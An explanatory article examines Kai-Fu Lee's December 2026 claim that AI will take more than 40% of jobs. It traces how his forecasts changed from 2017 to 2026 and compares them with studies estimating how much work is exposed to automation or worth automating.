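# Kai-Fu Lee's forecast that AI will take more than 40% of jobs

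## What Kai-Fu Lee said in December 2026

Kai-Fu Lee is a computer scientist and investor who once ran Google's business in China and now heads 01.AI, a Chinese company that sells artificial intelligence (AI) to other companies. In 2019 he forecast that AI could displace about 40% of the world's jobs within 15 years. On 2 December 2026 the American business magazine *Fortune* showed an interview with him at Brainstorm Tech International, its technology conference in Macau. In it he called 40% "a very conservative estimate".

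Lee's forecast combines a claim about technology, that AI has advanced faster than he expected, with a claim about employment. AI will reduce employment in a job only if it can do the work, employers use it for that work, and they then employ fewer people than they otherwise would. The first condition could be met without the others. New jobs may also appear elsewhere as old ones disappear.

### The interview

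Lee recorded his remarks some time before the audience in Macau watched them. Ganglani reported in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (2026) that Lee said, "I think, right now, 40% would be a very conservative estimate," and, "It would be a larger number than that." The reason he gave was that "the speed of large language models and agents was faster than my prediction."

A large language model is an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text and can write, answer questions, reason and program. An agent is a language model that has tools and a goal and carries out many steps on its own. In an accounts department, a language model can draft a reminder to a customer who has not paid, while an agent can find every unpaid invoice in the ledger, send the reminders and record the replies.

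According to *Fortune*'s headline, Lee thinks AI "will take far more than 40% of jobs", but neither "far" nor "take" appears in what Ganglani quotes him as saying about the number. More than 40% could mean 41% or 90%. Lee's phrase "very conservative" does suggest a wide gap, since hardly anyone who believed in 42% would use it, so the headline is a fair guess at his opinion.

Ganglani compares the remark only with the 2019 forecast. But Ma (2024), in *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*, reported that Lee had called another of his forecasts, 50% of jobs by 2027, "uncannily accurate". "Larger than 40%", with no date, is a retreat from that forecast, or at least a much vaguer claim.

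### Lee's career and his commercial interest

Lee began as a speech recognition researcher and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 with a system named Sphinx. According to ITPro's *AI expert claims 40% of jobs could be automated within 15 years*, Sphinx was the first system to recognise continuous speech from any speaker, without users having to train it on their voices or pause between words. Zuckerman writes in *Kai-Fu Lee on the Power of A.I. to Transform Humanity* that Lee joined Apple in 1990, worked at Microsoft from 1998 to 2005, and then moved to Google, where he became president of the China business. In 2009 he left to found Sinovation Ventures, an investment firm that backs Chinese technology companies. The firm manages US$2 billion, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), and Lee is still its chairman.

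Lee founded 01.AI in 2023 to build large models, but it no longer competes to build them. In January 2025 it moved most of the staff who trained its models to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. It now adapts models that other developers have released openly and combines them with data software for large organisations, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. Lee calls the product "Boss AI". It brings together a company's scattered data so that managers can question it directly, and he has described the firm as "China's Palantir", after the American data-analysis company, as 信報 reported in *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市*. 01.AI also advertises teams of AI agents for the managers who run each part of a business.

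*零一万物三周年内部讲话* (2026), an account by the Chinese business site 虎嗅網 of a speech Lee gave to his staff, reports that his company had audited revenue of 250 million yuan in 2025 and orders of more than 1.5 billion yuan by May 2026. In the speech, Lee set 2027 as the target for a stock market listing.

Lee also had a new book to sell, *AI Native: The Mandate to Transform Your Company*, a guide for chief executives to rebuilding a firm around agents. Penguin Random House published *AI Native* (2026) as an ebook on 15 September 2026 and in print on 3 November, a month before the Macau conference. A Chinese-language book, *The AI Future Is Here*, had come out in August, and Lee launched it at Peking University, as Beijing Daily reported in *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026).

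Lee earns money when companies conclude that agents can do much of their work, and he hopes to sell shares in such a business within about a year. He also gave some of the sales pitch in the *Fortune* interview, saying, "You could add 10,000 AI workers, each with IQ 300, to your company."

Lee's financial interest in AI doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence beyond his word, and he offered no data in the remarks that Ganglani quotes. He made the 40% forecast four years before 01.AI existed, though he had a stake in AI then too. MIT IDE's *The full impact of AI may still be unclear* reports that he told an earlier conference that half of Sinovation's $1.3 billion of investments had gone into AI.

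### An office of ten people

A figure like 40% can refer to several different quantities. For example, suppose an accounts office has ten people who each work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in total. Each job is made up of tasks, such as checking an invoice, chasing a late payment or explaining the month's figures to a manager. Suppose also that AI can take over tasks that fill 160 of the 400 hours.

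*Exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Exposure across this office is 40% when tasks are weighted by the hours they take. That average doesn't show how many whole jobs AI could do. If each of the ten people spends 16 hours a week on exposed tasks, AI can do part of every job but no whole job. If the 160 hours are instead the entire working week of four invoice clerks, four jobs are *technically automatable*, meaning existing or expected technology could do them, whatever the cost and whether or not an employer adopts it.

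Exposure doesn't change anyone's working life until *adoption*, when employers start using AI in their regular work. An office that never buys the software keeps its ten people, even though its exposure is still 40%. Buying the software may not change much either. In an August 2026 *People's Daily* article, *靠什么赢在AI时代*, Lee cited a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten companies used AI but only 39% had made a substantial financial return from it.

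If the office does adopt AI for all 160 hours, 240 hours of human work remain, enough for six full-time people. What happens to the other four depends on the manager and the customers.

If the amount of work coming in stays the same, the manager can dismiss four people and divide the remaining tasks among six. This assumes the tasks divide neatly and nobody needs to check the AI's work. If checking takes 40 hours a week, the manager can dismiss only three people.

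The manager might instead keep everyone. Each unit of output now takes only 60% of the human hours it used to, so ten people can produce about two-thirds more. If faster or cheaper service brings in that much extra work, all ten stay fully busy. If it brings in less, the manager can use the spare hours for neglected work, shorten the working week or cut some jobs after all.

The office can also shrink without dismissing anyone. If two people choose to leave each year and the manager does not replace them, six remain after two years. The four people who would have filled those posts lose out, but no count of layoffs will include them.

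*Displacement* is the loss of jobs to machines, not counting any new jobs created. *Net employment change* is the number of jobs created minus the number displaced over the same period. If an office replaces four clerks with AI agents but hires three people to supervise the agents and advise clients, displacement is four and the net change is minus one.

| What the office does | Exposure | People dismissed | Jobs displaced | Net employment change |
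|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not adopt AI | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same output, dismisses four | 40% | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Two-thirds more output, keeps all ten | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not replace four leavers | 40% | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Dismisses four, hires three for new work | 40% | 4 | 4 | −1 |

The number of jobs displaced can also differ greatly from the net change in employment across a whole country. Ganglani's article includes a McKinsey Global Institute projection that, by 2035, roughly 36 million jobs in the United States will be displaced and about 41 million created, a net gain of about five million.

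### What the remark leaves open

Lee did not replace 40% with a new percentage or give a new date. The 15 years of his 2019 forecast end around 2034, and the simplest reading is that he kept that deadline and now expects AI to have taken more than 40% of jobs by then. ("Right now" in his sentence refers to when he holds this opinion, not to when AI could take 40% of jobs.) But he could also have meant a later date or none in particular, and the forecast is hard to prove wrong without a stated deadline or an upper limit on the share of jobs.

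More importantly, he didn't say what he was counting. The only reason he gave, the speed of language models and agents, is about what AI can do. By itself, it supports only a higher estimate of how many jobs are exposed to AI or could technically be automated. His earlier forecasts don't settle the question, because they switch between jobs and tasks. The magazine Entrepreneur reported the 2019 figure as jobs that "could be done by machines", but at the conference MIT IDE describes, he had spoken of the share of "current job tasks" that AI could do. AI could do 40% of the tasks in the accounts office without being able to do all of anyone's job.

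Lee seems most likely to have meant displacement. In the same interview, he proposed taxing the wealth that AI creates to support displaced workers, and he would have had little reason to propose this if he expected employers not to use the technology. Ganglani does not quote him on net employment change.

Lee's forecast that more than 40% of jobs will go seems to conflict with his book, *AI Native*. Penguin's description of the book lists "AI will let us shrink the workforce" among the "four lies" that Lee thinks people tell chief executives. The two views are compatible if the companies that adopt AI grow and the jobs disappear at the competitors they beat. Lee gave a roughly similar example in his *People's Daily* article. He wrote that every company founded in the previous three months to make short video dramas was using AI from the start, and that demand for traditional film crews had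 fallen sharply. That can happen without any studio dismissing its crew, as long as the new studios never hire one.

### How others reported it

On 6 December the technology site Futurism published an article by Wilkins (2026), *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs*. The headline drops *Fortune*'s "far", which brings it closer to what Lee said, but "will replace" removes the uncertainty about what he was counting. Wilkins also says Lee has joined those who "warn of mass joblessness", a claim about net employment that does not appear in the quotations. Wilkins quotes the same words as Ganglani and links to *Fortune* as the source.

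The accounts differ most over the tax. In Ganglani's version, governments would tax the wealth AI creates and pass the money to displaced workers. In Wilkins's version, Lee wants to "tax AI labs" and set up "a kind of displacement and re-training fund". In *Fortune*'s article, Lee speaks of taxing "AI tycoons", and there is no mention of a fund or retraining. A tax on AI labs would miss anyone who gets rich by using AI. Retraining, unlike income support, helps displaced workers only if there are jobs for them afterwards.

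## Where the 40% figure came from and how his forecasts changed

Lee made a higher forecast before the one he now calls "very conservative". In 2017 he told the American business channel CNBC that AI would "probably replace 50% of human jobs", and Ma writes that he later said this would happen within ten years. According to Futurism's *Former Google China President Says AI Will Take Over Jobs*, he was already giving that timeframe on CNBC on 13 November 2017.

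In a February 2018 essay, part of MIT Technology Review's *Future of Work*, Lee referred to half of "our job tasks", which is a weaker claim than half of all jobs. In his book *AI Superpowers*, published that September, he wrote that within 15 years AI would "technically be able to replace" about 40% to 50% of American jobs, as quoted by Strategic Finance. But in an interview about the book, IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis—and Proposes a Solution*, he said that about 50% of jobs worldwide were "in danger". He said it was debatable whether they would disappear in 15, 20 or 30 years, but that their disappearance was "inevitable".

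The 40% forecast comes from Scott Pelley's January 2019 interview with Lee on *60 Minutes*, transcribed in CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*. Lee first said that automating driving, shops and restaurants was "going to displace about 40 percent of the jobs in the world" within 15 years. When Pelley asked him to confirm that technology would displace 40% of the world's jobs, Lee replied, "I would say displaceable," and then changed the deadline to "15 or 25 years". So the corrected forecast, which he revised in December 2026, was about how many jobs it would be technically possible to automate.

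A much higher number dates from February 2026, when Lee spoke with Changjian Jiang, a Chinese professor who works on AI governance, in a live broadcast. A summary on a Fudan University website, *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (2026), includes a prediction that AI able to complete 90% of human tasks will emerge within two to three years. The prediction is unattributed, but it is probably Lee's because the byline is "Kaifu LI", another spelling of his name.

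| Occasion | Percentage | Region | Deadline | What the forecast counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, 2017 | 50% | World | 10 years (2027) | Jobs that AI will "probably replace" |
| MIT Technology Review, February 2018 | 50% | Not stated | "Soon" | Tasks that AI and robots can do better, at almost no cost |
| *AI Superpowers*, September 2018 | 40–50% | United States | 15 years (2033) | Jobs that AI will "technically be able to replace" |
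| IEEE Spectrum, 2018 | About 50% | World | 15, 20 or 30 years (2033 to 2048) | Jobs "in danger" |
| *60 Minutes*, January 2019 | About 40% | World | 15 or 25 years (2034 or 2044) | "Displaceable" jobs |
| *Fortune* forum, March 2024 | 50% | World | 2027 | The 2017 forecast, which Lee stood by |
| Conversation with Jiang, February 2026 | 90% | Not stated | 2 to 3 years (2028 or 2029) | Tasks that AI can complete |
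| *Fortune* conference, December 2026 | More than 40% | World | None given | Not stated, probably displacement |

Lee's figure for jobs stayed between 40% and 50% from 2017 to 2024, but the deadline, the region and what he was counting kept changing. He seems to have repeated a round number from one interview to the next rather than making a new estimate each time, though he did once show how he arrived at it.

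### The sum behind the figure

*Estimates of job loss due to automation miss one big factor*, an article adapted from Lee's *AI Superpowers*, begins with other people's estimates for the United States. An Oxford University study predicted that 47% of jobs could be automated within a decade or two. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put 9% at high risk, and the consulting firm PwC put 38% at high risk by the early 2030s. Lee attributed much of the gap to whether researchers judged whole occupations or the separate tasks within them.

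Lee took PwC's 38% as "a reasonable guess" for *one-to-one replacement*, in which a machine takes over one worker's existing job. He then added about 10% for *industry-level disruption*, in which a new AI-based business removes the need for a whole kind of job without copying any worker. From the total of about 48%, he wrote that the United States would be technically able to automate 40% to 50% of its jobs within ten to twenty years.

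Even if the 38% and 10% figures are both right, 48% is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. Lee wrote that disruption would "affect" about 10% of the workforce and that job cuts in those industries would be steep but not total, so fewer than 10% of workers would lose their jobs this way. Adding the percentages is also correct only if no job belongs to both groups. Lee expected disruption to hit fast food, financial services, security and radiology hardest, and PwC may well have already counted some fast-food and security jobs in its 38%. The total would be 43% if half of the 10% were in both groups, and 38% if all of it were.

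Lee defended his preference for high numbers in *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2018. He said published estimates ran from 9% to about 46% (presumably he meant Oxford's 47%). He thought many of the think tanks behind them had overlooked that the United States and China were both driving AI forward, and that whole industries could change in ways that went beyond robots replacing cashiers one for one.

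Having two countries working on AI could speed up automation and so raise the share of jobs that AI can do by a given date, but Lee added no percentage points for this. He made more use of the idea in his IEEE Spectrum interview, where he argued that no country could hold automation back for long. If the United States slowed down driverless trucks to protect its drivers, Chinese companies would test theirs, improve them with the data and eventually export them, and the United States would have to give in. This argument is about adoption, while the 38% and the 10% are both about technical ability.

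The talk also supports the reason he gave in December 2026 for raising his forecast. In 2018 he was thinking of deep learning, which uses huge amounts of data to train a system for one narrow purpose, such as recognising faces or approving loans. He counted it as the only real breakthrough in 62 years of AI research. His forecasts assumed that no second one was coming, and he told the audience that this assumption "may very well be wrong". A single language model can do many kinds of work. That is a good reason to think 38% is now too low for one-to-one replacement, but working out how much too low would require a new version of PwC's study.

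### The two-second loan

One of Lee's examples of one-to-one replacement is a restaurant dishwashing robot made by a company that his firm, Sinovation, had funded. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the robot cost $300,000 and that a restaurant employing five dishwashers would earn that back in a year and a half. This implies that the five workers cost $200,000 a year, or $40,000 each. eWeek reported that seven of Sinovation's 45 investments were in companies on a path to replacing humans completely.

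His main example of industry-level disruption was a lending app, which he had also funded. A borrower downloads it, types in a few details and lets it collect data from the phone. About two seconds later it approves or refuses the loan.

The software behind such an app learns from earlier loans which kinds of borrower repaid. Its developers set the goal of a low default rate and do not have to specify which facts matter. Lee said that even a phone's battery level, which few loan officers would think to ask about, is slightly correlated with repayment. Each new loan adds to the data, so the predictions should keep improving. According to Lee, the app's default rate was already much lower than the banks'.

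The app's developers needed only good lending decisions, and they found a way to get them without a machine that could do all of a loan officer's tasks. Besides predicting who will repay, a loan officer might interview applicants, check their documents, explain a refusal and persuade someone to borrow less. A researcher using the task-based method would ask which of these tasks a machine could do. In 2018 machines couldn't do several of them, so the job would have looked fairly safe by that method.

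Suppose banks in one city employ 100 loan officers and the app wins 30% of the lending. If the banks cut staff in proportion to the business they lost, 30 jobs disappear, even though the app's owner never employed a loan officer. To win customers back, the banks may have to use similar software, and then some of the other 70 jobs disappear too.

The accounts office that never bought the AI software and kept all ten of its people could still lose its customers, and then those ten jobs, if a competitor used AI to offer the same service for much less. No survey of how firms use AI would connect those job losses with the technology.

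How many loan officers the app displaces depends on who borrows through it. People who want a small loan in two seconds may be people the banks always turned away, and lending to them takes no work from anyone. Mortgages and large business loans are also harder to decide from the data on a phone. Lee himself said the officers' jobs would go "to the extent this app becomes widespread". He gave no figures for the default rate, and he was an investor in the company.

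Language models have since blurred Lee's distinction between one-to-one replacement and disruption. In the article adapted from the book, he gave the news app Toutiao, which employed no editors, as another example of disruption. He wrote that machines could not read and understand an article, judge whether it suited the app's audience or discuss it with a reporter, but that Toutiao only needed an algorithm to pick stories people wanted to read. A language model can now do a good part of what he thought only an editor could. His 38% for one-to-one replacement should therefore be higher today, but it would also include more of the jobs he counted separately in the 10% for disruption. Raising the 38% and still adding the full 10% would count those jobs twice.

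### From technical ability to unemployment

Lee stressed that he did not expect 40% to 50% of Americans to be out of work, because social friction, regulation and "plain old inertia" would slow the loss of jobs and new jobs would make up for some of it. He thought these could together cut net unemployment caused by AI to between 20% and 25%, or even between 10% and 20%.

Out of every 100 American workers, then, 40 to 50 would have jobs that AI could technically do, and between 10 and 25 would end up without work. Lee didn't show how he got from the first range to the second, and the reduction combines the effects of friction and new jobs. Friction only postpones displacement, so any unemployment it prevents in 2033 could still arrive in 2043, whereas a new job can permanently make up for a lost one. If most of the reduction comes from friction, unemployment would keep rising after it reached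 20% to 25%. Lee did expect new jobs to come slowly. According to the Computer History Museum, he thought unemployment would take 20 to 25 years to level off.

Atkinson, an economist who heads a technology policy think tank in Washington, rejected both of Lee's numbers in a review that shares the book's title, *AI Superpowers*. He wrote that "most legitimate studies" put the share of jobs AI would replace at 10% to 25% and the resulting unemployment below 8%, but he named none of these studies in the review. He also accused Lee of assuming that a job lost to automation is gone for good, and argued that the money a company saves eventually pays for work elsewhere. That is a little unfair to Lee, who had allowed for new jobs when he cut his estimate in half. They disagree about how many new jobs there will be and how soon they will appear.

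If Lee were to make the same reduction today, "more than 40%" would become a much smaller number of people without work.

### How "displaceable" became "displaced"

In *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee's forthcoming book, 'AI Superpowers'*, McGregor guessed that reviewers would seize on the 40% to 50% figure, and reminded his own readers that it referred to "technical ability". Some reviewers did misread the figure. Strategic Finance quoted Lee's sentence with the word "technically" in it, but then compared the figure with American unemployment in 1933, at the worst of the Great Depression. The magazine concluded that the 1933 rate, 24.9%, was "only half of what Lee foresees as possible". But Lee's upper estimate for unemployment was 25%.

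Coverage of the 2019 forecast also mixed "could" and "will" before the interview aired. Three days before the broadcast, Reisinger (2019), in *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*, wrote that, in Lee's view, robots *will* replace 40% of the world's jobs, despite the "could" in the headline. WDEF's preview of the programme, *Expert says AI will displace 40% of world's jobs*, has "will" in the headline, but its first sentence is about jobs that "could be done by machines".

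Lee shares the blame with journalists. He used the word "displace" himself and took it back only when Pelley questioned it. He also told IEEE Spectrum that the disappearance of half the world's jobs was inevitable, which is a much stronger claim than saying AI will be technically able to do those jobs.

The American figure also became a global one. South China Morning Post's *A jobless future is coming, says China tech guru Kai-Fu Lee* presented the book's 40% to 50% as a share of jobs "globally". Lee gave world figures in his own interviews too, but the calculation in his book doesn't support them. It adds his own 10% to PwC's 38%, and both figures are for American jobs. A country with more farmers and fewer office workers would need its own estimate.

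Wages also affect whether AI displaces workers. The $300,000 dishwashing robot, which replaces five dishwashers, pays for itself in a year and a half where each dishwasher costs the restaurant $40,000 a year. Where each costs $10,000, it takes six years, even before paying for repairs. The job is equally automatable in both places, but the second restaurant has far less reason to buy the robot. PwC was optimistic about China, suggesting in September 2018 that AI could create nearly 100 million jobs there over two decades, as Sixth Tone's *Will an AI Revolution Help or Hurt China's Labor Market?* reported. Lee published a commentary the same day predicting that China and India would struggle.

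### Checking his record

In March 2024, Lee called the 2017 forecast "uncannily accurate" and gave as his reason that other people's opinions had changed. He told *Fortune*'s editor that people had criticised him as too aggressive, but that since the arrival of generative AI (systems that produce text and images) "everybody's on the bandwagon and believing that is the correct pace." This change in opinion doesn't show how many jobs AI had replaced, or could replace, by then.

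Between 2017 and 2019, Lee changed his forecast from 50% of jobs in ten years to 40% in 15, a much slower pace. In December 2026 he raised the 2019 figure, but it is unclear whether he went above his original 50%. His statement that AI advanced faster than he predicted could be true of the 2019 forecast but not the 2017 one.

The period covered by the 2017 forecast ends in November 2027. The forecast will be easy to check as a prediction of displacement, because national statistics offices count how many people work in each occupation. Researchers can compare those counts with 2017's, starting with the jobs Lee expected to go early, such as telemarketing and customer service. It would be difficult to attribute small changes to AI, but researchers would notice if half the world's jobs had disappeared. In December 2026 Wilkins wrote that mass joblessness had "yet to materialize on any meaningful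 scale", so nearly all of the losses would have to come in the next eleven months for Lee to be right.

Lee could still be right about technical ability, particularly if AI that can do 90% of human tasks arrives by 2029. But "probably replace" is a poor description of jobs that people are still doing.

The book's forecast has a deadline of September 2033. It concerns only technical ability, so employment figures can't settle it. To test it fairly, researchers would need to take a random sample of the jobs Americans held in 2018 and check whether any machine has done each whole job to an employer's standard. To allow for industry-level disruption, they would also have to check whether any company serves the same customers without employing anyone in that job. Loan officers arguably met this second condition in 2018, at least for small loans. Researchers would need to agree on the rules beforehand,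 because earlier studies of the same country produced estimates as far apart as 9% and 47%.

The *60 Minutes* forecast reaches its deadline in January 2034, and checking it would require the same exercise for the whole world. If the share of jobs is only 30% then, Lee can point out that he also said 25 years, which moves the deadline to 2044. His forecasts for individual occupations would be easier to check, but they were vague too. In the CBS transcript he expects AI to disrupt driving jobs in 15 to 20 years, while Reisinger and WDEF both quote him as saying 15 to 25.

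## How the share of jobs open to automation is calculated

The lowest and highest American estimates that Lee compared, 9% and 47%, are based on the same expert judgements. Two Oxford researchers calculated the 47% figure by scoring whole occupations, and a team working for the OECD calculated the 9% figure by applying those scores to individual workers.

### Scoring occupations

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) starts with O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks in each occupation and rates the skills it requires. The paper covers 702 occupations and about 138 million jobs.

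Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought the best computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

To score the other 632 occupations, they picked nine O\*NET ratings for things they expected machines to find difficult for another decade or two. Three of the ratings concern physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and working in cramped spaces), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern dealing with people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). They then trained a classifier, a program that finds patterns in labelled examples and uses them to label new cases. The classifier combines an occupation's nine ratings into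 one number, *f*, and converts it into a probability that the occupation is automatable:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an *f* of about 0.85 gives 70%.

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70%, then added up the workers in those occupations, who made up 47% of American employment. Another 19% of workers were in occupations between 30% and 70%, and 33% were in occupations below 30%. The cut-off is crude because an occupation that scores 71% adds all its workers to the total, while one that scores 69% adds none.

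To test the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the 70 labelled occupations and compared its predictions with their own labels for the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the classifier ranked the first above the second about 89% of the time. This showed that the researchers had labelled occupations consistently, but not that they were right about which occupations machines could do. They acknowledged that nobody can judge that until someone automates the occupation.

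The 47% is the share of jobs that could technically be automated, the same quantity as in Lee's book. Frey and Osborne did not consider whether a machine would be cheaper than a worker, and they gave the timescale only as "perhaps a decade or two". They also did not try to forecast which jobs people would have in future.

### Scoring workers

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used an OECD survey in which workers report their own tasks.

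They first matched each American in the survey with Frey and Osborne's score for that person's occupation. The survey recorded only broad occupational groups, so each person matched several scores, and they used a statistical procedure to estimate which was the most likely. Next they measured how the scores varied with the tasks people reported and with their education, income, type of employer and other characteristics. They used this relationship to predict a new score for every worker. Only 9% of American workers scored at least 70%. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9%, and the national figures ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

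An invented occupation shows how the two methods can differ so much. Suppose 1,000 people work as parcel claims clerks, who handle complaints about lost and damaged parcels. The occupation has low ratings for originality and negotiation, so the classifier gives it a probability of 85%, and Frey and Osborne's method adds all 1,000 clerks to the total. A survey then finds that the clerks have three different kinds of working day:

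| What the clerks do | Clerks | Score from their own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Enter claims alone at a computer | 80 | 82% |
| Enter claims, phone customers and work in a team | 620 | 62% |
| Negotiate settlements and train new staff | 300 | 35% |

Arntz and colleagues' method counts only the 80 clerks who work alone, or 8% of the occupation. With a cut-off of 60% instead of 70%, it would count 700 clerks. Their actual results also had far more jobs with middling scores than Frey and Osborne's did, so the 9% figure probably depends heavily on the cut-off.

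Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but Arntz and colleagues report that only 24% of them do their job without any group work or face-to-face contact. For shop assistants, the probability was 92%, and only 4% work without such contact.

Dealing with people protects a job from automation less than these percentages suggest. Bookkeepers may meet as a team only because several people share the work, so the meetings can end when AI does it. Customers can also switch to a service with no staff to talk to, as borrowers did with the lending app Lee funded.

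Some of the drop from 47% to 9% may also be a statistical effect. A model that predicts scores from incomplete information pulls its predictions towards the average. If workers' answers revealed nothing about how automatable their jobs were, the model would give everyone the average score. That average is almost certainly below the 70% cutoff for high risk, since a third of Americans worked in occupations that scored under 30%. The method would then find no high-risk jobs. The actual answers do contain information, but it is hard to tell how much of the drop reflects real differences between workers.

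Lee's starting figure of 38% lies between the two results, but that doesn't make it more accurate than either. Both results depend on 70 labels from 2013. As evidence that machines lacked social intelligence, Frey and Osborne mentioned an annual contest in which chat programs kept failing to convince judges that they were human. They expected jobs that need originality and social skills to be safe for a decade or two. Language models have made that assumption much weaker, so the labels need replacing, and scaling the 47% up a little isn't enough. A classifier trained on new labels might rank the occupations in a very different order.

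### Exposure to language models

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023) counts a task as exposed if access to a language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 sorted American work tasks into three groups: not exposed, exposed with a language model alone, and exposed only with extra software built around the model.

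Eloundou and her colleagues estimated that about 15% of tasks were exposed to a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% when software built on the model was included. They also estimated that around 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half exposed.

Under this definition, people may still have to do much of an exposed task. The ten-person accounts office spends 160 of its 400 weekly hours on exposed tasks. If AI halves that time, it frees 80 hours, the equivalent of two full-time jobs rather than four.

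Later estimates use other definitions. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, found in *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025) that a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI. Only 3.3% were in the most exposed group, where AI could do most of the tasks. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that AI will affect almost 40% of jobs around the world, according to MIT Sloan. Unlike Lee's forecast, the IMF's figure includes jobs in which AI would make people more productive without replacing them.

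*Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model, uses a stricter test, counting a job as exposed only if generative AI could automate at least 50% of its activities. If all ten people in the accounts office spend 16 of their 40 hours on exposed tasks, this test counts none of their jobs, while a test that required any exposure would count all ten. If four of the ten instead do all 160 hours of exposed work, both tests count 40% of the jobs.

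| Estimate | Quantity | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Jobs in occupations with a probability of automation above 70% | United States | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | Jobs with a score of at least 70% based on the worker's own tasks | 21 OECD countries | 9% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | Tasks that a language model could at least halve in length | United States | 15% |
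| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | The same, with extra software | United States | 47–56% |
| IMF | Jobs that AI will affect, for better or worse | World | Almost 40% |
| ILO, 2025 | Jobs in occupations with some exposure | World | 25% |
| ILO, 2025 | Jobs in the most exposed occupations | World | 3.3% |

### Which tasks are worth automating

None of these estimates includes the cost of automation. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes that cost for computer vision, AI that interprets images.

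"Beyond AI Exposure" describes a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera and an AI system could do the checking, but this would save only about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to build and maintain.

The researchers made the same comparison across American business. They identified 420 tasks that depend on vision, surveyed people who knew the work to find out how accurate a system would have to be, and estimated the cost of building one and running it for five years. Then they compared that cost with the pay of the people doing the task at each firm. At the prices of the time, the work worth automating accounted for 23% of the pay for vision tasks.

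The 23% is a share of the pay for vision tasks, not a share of jobs. Although 36% of American jobs included at least one vision task, those tasks accounted for 1.6% of all pay, and the tasks worth automating accounted for 0.4%.

To get the 23%, Svanberg and colleagues also assumed that every firm pays for its own system. If 1,000 similar bakeries shared one, they could save $14 million a year between them, enough to justify a much more expensive system. The researchers calculated that automation would be worthwhile for 88% of the pay for vision tasks if a single system did each task for the whole country.

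Some of the same researchers later allowed for AI that does only part of a task, in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026). Their result depends far more on how many firms share the cost of a system than on what the AI can do. Single firms would automate work worth 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks. The figure rises to 96.7% when all the firms in an industry group share a system, and to 99.6% when the whole economy does.

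### Acemoglu's 5%

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, is the best-known source of a low estimate. In his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he estimated that AI would be able to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years. A critic on the forum LessWrong sets out the calculation in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*. Acemoglu took from Eloundou and her colleagues the estimate that about 20% of tasks are exposed, and from Svanberg and hers the estimate that 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating:

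$$0.20 \times 0.23 = 0.046$$

Acemoglu then multiplied this 4.6% by an average cost saving of 14.4%, which gives a rise in productivity of about 0.66% over the decade. He used this calculation to forecast economic growth, and it does not include a count of jobs.

Both inputs are open to question. The 20% is much closer to Eloundou and her colleagues' result for a language model alone than to their result with extra software. Citing the same study, Svanberg and colleagues say language models could at least partly automate about 50% of tasks. Using 50% instead of 20% would raise Acemoglu's 4.6% to 11.5%.

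The 23% figure is an even weaker guide to language models, because it comes from computer vision. It is also an estimate of what was worth automating at the prices of the time, but Acemoglu applied it to the next ten years. It applies to firms that each build their own system, whereas most firms buy access to a language model that the developer also sells to others.

In an essay published in July 2026, Acemoglu wrote that AI could technically automate about 20% of work, but that slow adoption by companies would limit the actual figure to about 5% within ten years, according to Sina's *10年内仅5%* (2026). He conceded that the 5% was only an estimate. Both numbers are the same as in 2024, but he now attributes the gap between them to the speed of adoption instead of the cost of automation. In June he told Fortune (2026), "People are saying such stupid things. I can't believe it," about talk of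 AI automating every job.

Acemoglu's case now rests mainly on reliability. In the essay, which 虎嗅網 published in Chinese, he argues that AI is still far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs, and that tools that do impressively in the laboratory give companies weaker results in ordinary work. One example is speech recognition, the field in which Lee began his career. A dictation program called Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers gained almost nothing from the technology over the next two decades. Acemoglu blames company takeovers, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems. The error rate was probably also a problem, because at 95% accuracy someone has to find and correct about ten mistakes in a 200-word letter.

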